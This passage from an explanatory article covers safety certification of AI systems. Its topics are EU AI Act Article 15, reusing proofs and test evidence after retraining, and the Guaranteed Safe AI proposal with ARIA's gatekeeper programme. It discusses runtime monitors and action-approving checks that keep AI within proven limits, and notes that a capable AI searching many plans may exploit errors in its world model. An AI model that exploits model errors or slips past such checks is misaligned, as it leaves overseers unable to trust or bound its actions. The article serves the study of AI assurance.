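Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against corrupted training data, tampered pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't require a proof, but the information in a good certificate would help show compliance.

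*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components of electricity and water supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation.

The Act leaves aircraft and cars to their own sectors' legislation, which must take the Act's requirements into account. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as aviation's response to this obligation. The hospital's network-defence agent probably falls outside Article 15 too, because the Act's introductory text does not count components used only for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure.

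### What a change does to the certificate

Developers normally freeze a certified network but still want to improve it. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told the journalist Alex Scerri that his company locks its algorithm after verification and can periodically load an improved version into the aircraft. Each new version needs new evidence. Under EASA's guidance, even a change of computer or development environment requires an impact analysis to identify which objectives the developer must meet again. In a panel discussion reported by Evans, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation said that industry and regulators have yet to define a way to update models without full recertification.

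If the assurance case records which claim depends on which assumption, engineers can limit the work:

| Change | Evidence that usually survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | proofs about the vehicle, monitor and fallback | network proofs, error rates |
| New processor or software library | proofs about the physics | rounding bounds, timing tests, proofs about compiled code |
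| New camera | controller proof | perception error rates, limits on sensor attacks |
| New city or season | proofs whose conditions still hold | error rates, weather and traffic frequencies |
| Patched monitor | perception error rates for the same routes | monitor proof, switching times |
| Newly published attack | proofs that already cover it | attacker model, measured resistance to attack |

A known security flaw can break the certificate's assumptions until engineers patch it, but the patch changes the certified software. If the patched program runs in its own isolated partition and the safety proof assumes nothing about the program's behaviour, engineers can install the patch without repeating the proof. They must still check that the patch hasn't changed the partition's permissions.

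The simplest way to reuse a proof after retraining is to keep the contract between the network and the rest of the loop. In the earlier example, the proof that $|x| \le 1$ required only that the network's command stay within 0.1 of $-0.3x$. The loop proof holds for any retrained network that meets this condition, so engineers only have to verify the network again. If the new network's commands stay only within 0.12 of $-0.3x$, the best available limit becomes $|x| \le 1.2$, and the verifier must check the network over that larger range.

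Engineers can also bound the difference between the two networks. Suppose a proof shows that the old network's distance estimate is at most 1.7 metres too high throughout a region, and the braking rule allows for 2 metres. If a verifier proves that the new estimate never differs from the old one by more than 0.2 metres in that region, the new estimate is at most 1.9 metres too high. Comparing outputs on sample images wouldn't be enough, because the bound must hold throughout the region.

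A third method reuses the verifier's search. If a branch-and-bound proof has 1,000 final cases and each split produced two cases, the verifier also examined 999 larger cases that it couldn't settle. After a small change to the weights, the verifier can start from the 1,000 final cases and split only those it can no longer prove, which can nearly halve the work. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) develop this idea in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*. The verifier recalculates every bound for the new weights, so a poor starting point can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

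Reusing test data is riskier. Engineers can run a new network on the old test cases, but only if those cases didn't influence its training. If they choose among 20 finished candidates on the basis of the same 1,000 failure-free tests, they must allow for 20 chances of a lucky result. The limit on the failure rate, at 99% confidence, then rises from 0.46% to

$$\frac{\ln(20/0.01)}{1000} \approx 0.76\%$$

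This correction isn't valid if the developers look at the failures, retrain the network and test it again on the same cases. They then need new test data.

### Can such certificates cover general AI?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to far more general AI systems. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof or probability bound that the system meets the specification in the world model. A braking proof has the same structure, but its world model needs only a few equations.

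The main objection is that nobody can build an adequate world model for the most important dangers. Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the systems involved are too complex to model or measure in enough detail. Proving that a newly designed molecule is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effects throughout the human body.

A simple bound shows why a better verifier doesn't answer this objection. Let $\epsilon$ be the proven limit on the probability of harm if the world behaves as the model allows, and let $q$ be the probability that it doesn't. Then

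$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \epsilon + q$$

With $\epsilon$ at one in a million and $q$ at 1%, the total is still about 1%. A capable AI system can also increase $q$. If it searches a million plans for the one with the best predicted result, it may well pick a plan that looks good only because the model is wrong about it.

Supporters reply that a world model can allow a range of outcomes wherever knowledge is uncertain, just as the lane-keeping proof allowed any gust of wind up to a limit. The model can also be specific to a task, so an AI system that schedules power stations needs a model of the electricity grid but not of human biology. During operation, a monitor can compare events with the model and switch to a fallback when they don't match.

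These replies are convincing for the grid, where engineers already have good models and can often intervene before a problem spreads. They are weaker for a general assistant, whose answers affect the world through the decisions of the people who read them. If the model allowed for every possible human reaction, almost no useful answer could be proved safe. A monitor also can't prevent the harm if that harm is the first sign that the model is wrong.

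Zheng and colleagues add that for many open-ended tasks it is difficult even to specify safe behaviour. They propose a verified mechanism that approves or rejects each action. This makes the problem smaller, because the check needs a model of only the actions it controls, such as opening a valve or changing a firewall rule.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with £59 million and Dalrymple as director, to test the more ambitious proposal. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that helps construct world models and proofs and lets another AI system act only within proven limits. The planned applications included energy networks, where usable models already exist. Success there would show that the method works on large engineered systems but wouldn't answer Dickson's objection about biology and society.
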